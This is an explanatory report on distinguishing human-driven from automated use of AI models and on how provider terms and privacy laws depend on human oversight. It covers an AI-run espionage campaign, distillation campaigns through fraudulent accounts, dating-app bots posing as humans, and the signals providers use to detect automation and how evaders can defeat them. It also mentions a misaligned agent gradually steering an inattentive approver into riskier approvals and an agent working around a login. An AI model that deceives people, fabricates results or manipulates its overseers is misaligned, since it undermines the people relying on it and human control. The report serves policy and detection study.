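# Telling human-driven from automated AI use, and whether rules can depend on it

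## The question, the parties and the kinds of rule

Use of a large AI model is human-driven when a person decides each step, or nearly each step, of what the model does. It is automated when software sends the requests and acts on the answers without a person deciding each step. AI companies and lawmakers increasingly want different rules for the two. Such rules work only if someone can tell which kind of use is happening, even when the user wants to hide it.

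One operation can combine human-driven and automated use. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

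People chose the targets, approved moving from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and decided at the end which data to take and keep. In its web summary of the report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. The full report gives two examples. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In the other, the AI spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. The person's share of the time was therefore about 3 to 5 percent, well under the 10 to 20 percent figure, presumably because the larger figure also counts the work of setting up the campaign.

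The activity was sustained, which eventually triggered detection. The evidence of automation included the pace and volume of requests, which numbered in the thousands at the peak and often came several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) Far more data also went in than text came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the AI was sifting stolen files and not writing explanations for someone to read. The conclusion that this was automated use looks safe, since nobody types several requests a second. The 80 to 90 percent estimate is less certain. Anthropic names its inputs but not the calculation, and it sees only Claude usage, so the estimate would miss anything the attackers did by hand or with other tools.

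Although the campaign was automated, it had a human in the loop, meaning a person who can approve, correct or stop the system while it works. The operators had to validate what Claude gave them because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. The attackers would have satisfied a rule that required only a person's approval before each consequential step.

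In cases from earlier in 2025, Anthropic had still found people directing intrusions throughout. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, by which time the newer pattern had spread to every class of attacker under investigation, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

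### Chat apps, APIs and agents

A chat app is a web page or phone application where a person types and reads. An API is the interface through which a program calls the model. API traffic is not always unattended, because many products call an API each time their user presses enter.

A harness is the software around a model that sends it requests in a loop and carries out its actions. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who want Gemini models to operate a browser, phone or desktop computer, describes a loop with four steps. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model returns a suggested action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the action, then sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The suggested action is a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to use a browser,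 a database or some other tool. An agent is a model running in a loop like this one, and a session is a series of requests that belong to one task.

Google's safety system can label a suggested action as allowed, blocked, or needing the user's confirmation. But the developer's program is what asks the user, and Google can learn the answer only from that program. Most attempts to check remotely whether a person approved something have the same problem.

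"Agentic" and "automated" describe different properties. Use is agentic when the model takes actions through tools. If a programmer has a coding agent propose one change at a time, and reads and approves each change before it runs, the use is agentic but human-driven. If a company has a model label the day's customer emails every night as complaints, orders or questions, with nobody watching, the use is automated but not agentic, because the model has no tools and takes no actions. A rule about agents would burden the careful programmer and miss the batch job, while a rule about automation would cover the batch job even though it is nearly harmless.

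A session can also switch from human-driven to automated partway through. A programmer may get tired of approving every change, tell the agent to continue by itself, and leave for lunch. The account, model and harness stay the same.

### Operator, account holder, overseer

The question "Is there a human?" can mean three things: whether a person is operating the session, who is answerable for the account, and whether the person's oversight is real. People often confuse these and treat evidence about one as if it answered another.

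Contracts determine who is responsible for an account's use, at least between a company and its customer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the account holder responsible for all activity under the account, as do OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT for individuals. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), in the version of November 13, add that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agentic features. Users are also responsible for what those features do on their behalf, including purchases, and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

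None of this requires a person at the keyboard. It also doesn't establish who the operator is. In one of its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that intruders had stolen an organisation's API key, the secret code that links a program's requests to a paying account, and used it to attack others for roughly three weeks. An identity check on the account holder would have found a legitimate organisation.

Oversight is separate from both operating a model and answering for the account. If a bank clerk pastes each loan application into a chat window and copies the model's verdict into the file without reading it, a person operates every step and the bank answers for the account, but nobody oversees the decisions. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight within tight limits, with an alarm that wakes her when it reaches one and a switch that stops it, does almost none of the operating, yet she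 oversees the agent fairly well. A passport scan would show a provider who holds either account, and a puzzle that only people can solve would show, at best, that someone was present when it appeared. Neither would show whether anyone oversees the model's work, which is what matters to the loan applicant.

### Who needs the answer, and what each can see

The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, needs to know whether a person or a program is operating a session if it wants to price, limit or forbid automated use. It can see the requests and replies, their timing and volume, and the account behind them, but not the user's surroundings, what the harness does after a reply arrives, or the same user's activity on a competitor's model.

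OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it dropped that requirement in November 2022 and switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations. The version in force since November 20, 2026 does require advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a related ban on unauthorised resale, including by services that "misrepresent the product or client being used". Intermediaries worry providers, probably because many users can arrive through one account, and the signals a provider would use to tell them apart may describe only the intermediary's software.

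A deployer, meaning a business or developer that builds a product on a provider's model, can see much more. It controls the screen, the login and the approve button, and it can log how long a reviewer had a file open. An employer that buys a ready-made product can have some of this access too. Under OpenAI's terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read employees' content and see logs of their use. The deployer is therefore the party most likely to know whether oversight is real. But a review rule usually binds the deployer, so it also has the least reason to report that its reviewers approve everything within seconds.

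A website operator can observe how a visiting agent loads pages, clicks and fills in forms. It cannot see the instruction the person gave the agent, the account with the AI provider, or any approval given before the order arrived. A regulator usually sees none of this as it happens and depends on records that the other parties keep.

### Bans on access, limits on agents, duties to review

The simplest rule is a ban on automated access. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to reach its services through "automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or where the company explicitly permits it. Anthropic sells automated use through its API, so the ban mainly serves to direct that use there. The Usage Policy supports the ban by prohibiting automated account creation and services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI's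 consumer terms are narrower on this point, forbidding users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" but not banning automated access as such.

Websites also write their own bans. The online marketplace eBay changed its terms from February 20, 2026, and PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents* quotes the new list of things that need eBay's permission. It includes buy-for-me agents, bots that run on language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". That review can happen off the site. If a shopper checks the basket in another window before their agent places the order, eBay receives the same order as if nobody had looked. On a plain reading, the shopper needs permission anyway, because the list includes buy-for-me agents whether or not anyone reviews their purchases.

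Other rules limit what agents may do, whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists examples of prohibited uses: spamming government services or crisis helplines, manipulating online polls, coordinating harassment across platforms, and bulk reporting people through abuse-reporting systems. The company describes them as illustrations of how its general policy applies to agents, and it wrote in its *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the list, that the guidance does not replace the policy. Someone who organises a harassment campaign by hand breaks the same rule. For most of this list, the provider has to determine only what happened in the session, not whether a person was operating it, so these limits are the easiest of the three kinds to apply.

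OpenAI's guidance for its own agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), tells users not to "automate actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". Buying shares is legal and ordinary. The guidance prohibits only automating it, so the rule depends entirely on the line between human-driven and automated use.

Some rules require human review, and the three companies word them quite differently. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to automate decisions that materially harm a person's rights in sensitive fields, such as employment, healthcare and finance, unless a human supervises. It does not define supervision. OpenAI bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and its November 2026 text extends "actions" to decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect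 a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. This is broader than Google's rule, which covers only harmful decisions, but OpenAI does not say who must review or what the review involves.

Anthropic is the most specific. Before a high-risk recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, or becomes a decision, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and must have the authority to change it. Qualified means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one. The areas run from legal advice and medical diagnosis to credit, tenancy, hiring, exam grading and immigration status. Anthropic lifts the duty, where the law allows, for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. It also exempts cases where the model applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual.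 (Laws that require human involvement have definitions of their own, and they do not all match this one.)

Anthropic has a different requirement for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if its connection to Anthropic drops, and limits on things like speed, force or dose must hold independently of the model. The requirement allows automated use with these safeguards, and it does not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment runs them.

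Anthropic says it enforces its policy through detection and monitoring, and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off users it suspects of breaking it. Monitoring suits rules about the pace of requests or the content of a task, but it is much weaker at detecting that a human review was skipped. When an insurance employee edits a model's draft denial or signs it unread, that happens in the insurer's own software, and Anthropic may receive no request.

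## What counts as human involvement

If a rule requires only that a person take part, an insurance employee who edits a model's draft denial and a colleague who signs one without reading it both count as involved. Involvement comes in degrees, so a rule that depends on it has to specify how much the person must decide, and when.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without its user. They sort agents by the role this leaves to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their running example, a user asks for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same across the five roles, and only the division of labour between user and agent changes.

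An operator plans the work herself, deciding to read existing reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a page when she clicks a button, and completes lines of code while she draws her charts. It carries out only what she has asked for or accepted.

A collaborator gets a draft plan from the agent and edits it. She hands over the reading and summarising and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. The two work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies her, and she decides to skip the article. If it starts inventing references, she can take over its share of the work.

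A user in the consultant role can comment on the agent's work, pause it or have it redo a step, but she can't take over. The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks her which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its sources seem reliable. She might tell it not to work on the statistics until she has seen its research questions.

The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or reaches an action she listed beforehand as needing her consent. It displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. At a login page, it asks her for a password and, if she has none, finds a way to continue without it. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm a bullet-point format it has already chosen, whereas an agent working with a user in the consultant role might have asked what she wanted the report to look like.

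An observer receives the finished report. She can read the activity log while the agent works and shut everything down with an emergency switch, but she cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

The operator's use is clearly human-driven, and the observer's is clearly automated. The approver's is automated with a human in the loop. Collaborators and consultants are harder to place, because a collaborator decides every step of her own half of the job but few steps of the agent's. Any line between human-driven and automated use will divide these middle cases somewhat arbitrarily.

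The scale also describes what a developer built, and a user can be less involved than the design allows. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would run the agent alone, then add more and more help from a user until it succeeds often enough. A certificate based on this test would show how much help the agent needs, but not how much supervision its users give it, which a regulator would also want to know. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an unsolved problem. It also notes that an agent that can earn money on its own after one click of approval poses similar risks to one that needs no click.

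The "user" in this framework can be another AI agent. This matters for rule-writers because an agent that consults its user at every step may be working without any person involved.

### Approving every action, or watching and stepping in

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without any manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

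Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. It attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise Claude. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, but once they stop approving actions they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

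Supervising an agent without approving each action can make sense. Suppose an agent makes 200 small edits to a program. A user who approves them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss that the agent has misunderstood the task. A user who follows the overall direction, runs the program's tests and stops the agent when it goes off task may catch the mistake sooner, with far fewer clicks.

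But the evidence that people do this is weaker than the explanation suggests. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had run about five a day. The rise may partly reflect who stays and becomes a heavy user. The figures are also group averages, so a group could show more auto-approval and more interruptions if some members watched closely while others walked away.

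Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32 percent of the time. In 17 percent of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already had enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Even so, the data support the conclusion that a user who has switched off approvals may still be supervising.

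Turn length roughly shows how long people leave the tool alone. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so users typically regain control within a minute. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic says growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. Since mid-January the 99.9th percentile has fallen somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

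Claude also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic treats this as a kind of oversight. It is an odd kind because the agent decides when a person gets a say, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may choose the wrong moments.

Anthropic concludes from this that lawmakers should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells Claude Code, which would be slower and less attractive if users had to approve every action. Outsiders also cannot rerun the analysis, because the data is private.

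The argument also has support outside Anthropic's data. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes on his blog that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

The objections to requiring approval for every action don't rule out requiring it for a few. A programmer can undo a bad edit, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. On its API, human involvement also seemed to fall as tasks grew more complex. A rule that required consent only before irreversible steps would avoid most of the friction of approving every action. It would also be easier to enforce than Anthropic's standard, because an approval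 leaves a record, while inspectors would have little evidence of whether someone was "in a position to intervene."

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

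On paper, at least, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities settled in 2018 stop a company from getting around the word "solely" in Article 22 by having an employee press a button at the end. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Netherlands has since published guidance for organisations that design such interventions. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025) summarises it as requiring meaningful involvement, so "a token gesture" does not take a decision outside Article 22.

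The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's position was that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. So the test concerns how much the outcome depends on the machine, as well as who signs. This is something an outsider can partly check, by counting how often the people at the end depart from the score. The count is ambiguous, however. Reviewers who never disagree may be asleep, or the scores may be good. (The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025.)

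California's privacy regulations contain a more explicit test. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of substantial replacement: a business "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

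- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* lists January 1, 2026 as the regulations' effective date, but the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. So in December 2026 the definition is law, but businesses have a few weeks left before they must comply with the duties attached to it. These duties include telling people beforehand, explaining the decision on request and, with exceptions, letting people opt out. They apply to significant decisions about lending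 and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed it in May 2025 to simplify things for businesses, and critics objected that companies could now avoid the rules by giving a human "even glancing involvement". The agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which replies to public comments, says that a business cannot certify itself out of the rules and that analysing the output "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". The critics had asked for similar wording in the regulation itself, but the agency declined because it said the text already covered the point. It did not specify how much time is necessary, and it added that a reviewer need not look at all the information.

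Colorado's new law, which also applies from January 1, 2027, is broader. It covers output that a company uses to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, provided the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Suppose a trained loan officer studies each score together with the rest of the file, has full authority to overrule it, and follows it 98 times in 100. Her review would probably take the bank outside California's rules, but Colorado's law would still apply. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself might count as the automated decision.

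The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, uses human involvement to help define "catastrophic risk". It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage this risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way for an incident to qualify is that the model, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The statute does not define oversight.

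The omission could matter. The people running the 2025 espionage campaign made only a few decisions themselves. The damage was nowhere near a billion dollars as far as anyone has reported, but suppose a similar attack reached that level. If those few decisions amounted to meaningful supervision, the attack would fall outside this clause, and the developer might have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident unless another clause applied. The care that criminals took over their work would then reduce what the state learns about it. A lawyer could argue just as well that a few minutes of approval after hours of unattended hacking is not meaningful. (Trading and telephone law have definitions of their own.)

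### Hard cases

A manager might schedule a model to assess 400 job applications overnight and read the results in the morning. This use is automated, because she only chooses the start time and software sends every request after that. There is also no human in the loop, since nobody can correct or stop the system while it runs. The hiring decisions may still be human if no applicant hears anything until she has gone through the results. But if she does that in two hours, she spends an average of 18 seconds on each applicant, which hardly seems enough for analysis in the Californian sense. If the system sends rejections overnight, her review comes after the decisions and is closer to an appeal.

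One person watching fifty agents can check only a sample of their work. If each agent worked in turns of 45 seconds, the Claude Code median, she would get a result about once a second. With 45-minute turns, she would get one every 54 seconds, and each would contain 45 minutes of work. She might still supervise them adequately if the agents work within tight limits, alarms flag the cases worth her attention, and mistakes can be undone. Without those safeguards, she is only observing. If the agents decide about people's loans or jobs, watching the group isn't the individual review that California's test requires.

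A person who clicks "approve" without reading has the approver's role but does less than an observer who reads the log. She fails the second condition of the Californian test, and European regulators would call her click a token gesture. But a person did click, at a plausible time and from the right account, so the record looks the same as a careful reviewer's unless the software also logged how long the file was open. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also worry that a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with its user's) could exploit an inattentive approver by gradually getting her to approve riskier actions.

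Suppose someone pastes text that an agent wrote into a chat window. If he told the agent what he wanted, read its draft and sent it because it made his point, he decided the step and the use is human-driven. If the agent writes every message and he copies each one across and carries the answer back without reading either, he is doing by hand what a harness does in software. His part slows the exchange to human speed, which may matter for rules about volume, but he decides nothing, so the use is automated even though a person sent every request.

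Disabled users show why the definition has to depend on who makes the decisions rather than who physically operates the computer. A man who can't hold a mouse may control a browser by voice, with software turning each command into a click. He decides every step, so his use is human-driven, even if the clicks look automated. Another man may have an agent fill in the forms to renew his prescriptions because each form would take him an hour. That use is automated, as it would be for anyone else, and broadening the definition of human-driven use to include it would also include everyone else who delegates the same task. If a website or provider bans automated use, it would be better to make an exception that lets him use the agent.

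## What an AI provider can tell from its own traffic

How well a provider can tell who made the decisions depends mostly on whose software sent the requests. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can group the program's requests into whole sessions and see when a user interrupted the agent or let it run without approvals. A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people. When requests come through the API from a customer's software, the provider has only indirect signals, and each can be misleading.

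### Product and credential

Whether a request comes through the API or a chat app is weak evidence of whether a person or a program sent it. A person may have triggered an API request by pressing enter, and people run scripts through chat apps even though the terms forbid it.

Human-written text in the traffic doesn't settle whether the use is automated either. In 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts of a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played most of the people a user could match with. Over two weeks the personas handled roughly 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. Those people wrote their own messages, and the apps told them they were talking to other humans. Nobody at the studio decided what the personas replied, so the use was automated, yet any single exchange looked like ordinary role-play.

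A credential, such as a subscription login or an API key, shows which account is in use, but several people may be using it. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller that had passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. No one person could type that much, so the account as a whole looks automated, but some of the customers may have been chatting, such as one who spent about an hour drafting a grant application.

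### Speed and hours

Extremely high request rates are a clear sign of automation. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a paper on running models efficiently, divides production traffic into batch and interactive requests. Batch jobs, such as rating the sentiment of every text in a database, send thousands to millions of requests at once, which no person could do by hand. Interactive requests arrive one or a few at a time and come from both chatbots and agents. A coding agent waits for each reply and acts on it before sending another request, so a provider that counts simultaneous requests will group it with a person chatting.

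The pause before the next request is more informative. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, distinguishes model calls that a tool triggers from those that follow a gap at a human pace. A harness can return the contents of a file in a fraction of a second, while a person has to read the reply first. But if the agent starts a set of tests that takes ten minutes, the pause looks like a person taking a break. High concurrency can have the opposite effect and make human-driven use look automated. A hospital may send requests from 300 clinicians through one key, all typing their own requests, and a single person's instruction can set several agents working at once.

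Human use also follows daily and weekly cycles. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted all year, even as the mix of models and request types changed. *BurstGPT* (2024) found the same cycles in chat traffic but irregular, dense bursts in API traffic.

Those patterns describe whole services. For a single account, constant activity day and night for a week rules out one person working alone, but not an office with staff in three time zones. Activity limited to office hours is even weaker evidence of a person, because programmers start their agents when they get to work and companies can schedule batch jobs for any hour.

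### Tool calls

After a model calls a tool, the harness sends the result back in a new request that nobody typed. A provider can therefore try to separate requests triggered by a person's message from those triggered by a tool's result. *SMetric* (2026) did this on Bailian, Alibaba's model-serving platform. It collected traffic from two clusters that served a paid coding agent, covering the same two busy hours on May 29, 2026, and recorded whether a human or the agent had triggered each request.

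The label shows what set off the request, but not whether anyone approved the action before it, because approvals happen in the harness.

For the API half of its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, each together with the developer's standing instructions and the preceding conversation. Claude judged that 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and that 73 percent had a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

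Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. When Anthropic checked a number of calls by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved. A transcript can contain a person's words without anyone steering the model, for instance when software passes a customer's message to the model for moderation. If the "nobody involved" label is as reliable as the check suggests, at least a quarter or so of the calls had no person taking part, as far as the transcripts could show.

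The 20-point gap between simple and complex tasks is less certain. Claude may have made this mistake more often on simple jobs, and moderating a message is a fairly simple job. In that case, part of the gap would come from the classifier rather than from how people work.

The true share of actions that someone reviews could be higher than the upper bound, which covers only the involvement that a transcript could reveal. Anthropic can't see any review that happens in the customer's own software after the model has answered. It also can't tell which actions are real. It doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts are tests.

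The percentages are also shares of actions, not customers, so an agent that makes 400 edits to a program counts 400 times as much as one that books a restaurant table with a single call. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

Anthropic analysed single tool calls because it has "no reliable way" to link independent API requests into sessions. A request usually includes the conversation so far, so an analyst can see what came before a tool call. But customers build their own harnesses, which may split a task among agents with separate conversations or shorten the history along the way. An analyst then can't tell, for example, that 500 harmless-looking calls were one job that ran unattended all night.

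The requests in *SMetric* carried no session identifier either, and the researchers reconstructed the sessions afterwards. That doesn't contradict Anthropic, because *SMetric* covered one known product, while Anthropic's API serves thousands of customers with different designs. Joining requests also means storing and comparing what customers send, and Anthropic wants methods that do this without exposing that data. Since the release of Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't alter the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This may help, because an unaltered history should be easier to follow from one request to the next, though Anthropic presents the change only as a defence against copying.

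### Regular timing

A timer should send requests at more even intervals than a person does. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post, made it possible to test this. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at set intervals to check the site and perhaps post. An owner can also tell the agent to post at any time. Posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion attracted worldwide attention, and Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, investigated whether the agents had produced them unprompted.

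*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. For example, gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 45, 7 and 180 minutes have a mean of 58.5 and a standard deviation of about 72, so the coefficient is about 1.2. Because the coefficient is a ratio, it can be used to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

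Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and 29.9 percent fell in between. The other 82 percent of the 55,932 agents had posted too rarely to classify. The shares depend on the choice of data. Li's version from five days earlier, which covered ten days instead of fourteen and required only three posts, classed 26.5 percent as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced.

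Li did not know the true status of any agent, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned shutdown. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after a security breach, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The site reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that human-directed agents returned first.

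This check is weaker than it looks. The 36.9 percent is almost the same as the overall share in the earlier version, and using the later figure of 54.8 percent instead shrinks the difference from 51 points to 33. Li also reports that 47.9 percent of active agents were autonomous in the days just after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents, which needed no reconnecting and so resumed before people did. That contradicts the account of the first six hours.

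The outage may have changed how Li classified some agents. An agent with fifty gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 48 hours would score about 1.25 and count as human-influenced. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second, but not the gap left by the outage.

The method also depends on OpenClaw's cycle and on agents posting nearly every time they wake. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfectly regular schedule and posts with probability p each time. The number of cycles between posts has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1−p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1−p). An agent that posts a quarter of the times it wakes scores about 0.87 and lands in the middle group, even without any human involvement. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

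The length of the cycle is uncertain. Li puts it at four hours or more, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a default of 30 minutes. The paper also identifies six changes to Moltbook's instructions to agents over 40 days, and traces a halving of daily posts after March 1 to one of them. A change like this can shift the timing of thousands of agents without any owner doing anything.

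A provider has timestamps for every account and could compute the same coefficient, but the result may be reversed on its traffic, with automated use burstier than human use. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found coefficients above 1 for the arrival of requests to general-purpose models, probably in part because programs submit them in batches. Bursts were less common in role-playing, where people usually type to a chatbot. These figures pool many users, while Li scored one agent at a time, so the comparison is rough. Timing also varies among automated agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six AI agents that browse the web and found that Claude's requests were fast and consistent and Gemini's were slow but evenly spaced, while those of ChatGPT and AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, varied widely.

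Very regular timing over a long run is good evidence that requests are sent on a schedule, but irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is sending them. An automated user could easily satisfy a rule that treated irregular timing as proof of a person.

### Repeated templates and linked accounts

Companies that copy a rival's model have strong reasons to hide, so their campaigns are a hard test of what a provider can detect. They use distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that together drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax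 for over 13 million.

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

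Flagging repetition alone would also catch honest businesses. An insurer's software may wrap every customer's question in the same page of instructions, so a person may have typed part of a prompt even when the rest comes from a shared template. Anthropic also looked at how narrowly the requests focused on skills valuable for training a model, and at links between the accounts.

Anthropic linked traffic to each company using different evidence. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, although Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the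 traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Any one of these links can have an innocent explanation. A university department may pay for forty accounts with one card, and thousands of unrelated programs run on the hour. Close timing between accounts is stronger evidence when it recurs, as it did on Moltbook. Li found that four accounts there wrote 32 percent of the comments collected in the first ten days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their share later fell to 0.5 percent, and the 12-second pattern disappeared.

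By September 2026 Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gives enough detail about four to work out how busy the average account was:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
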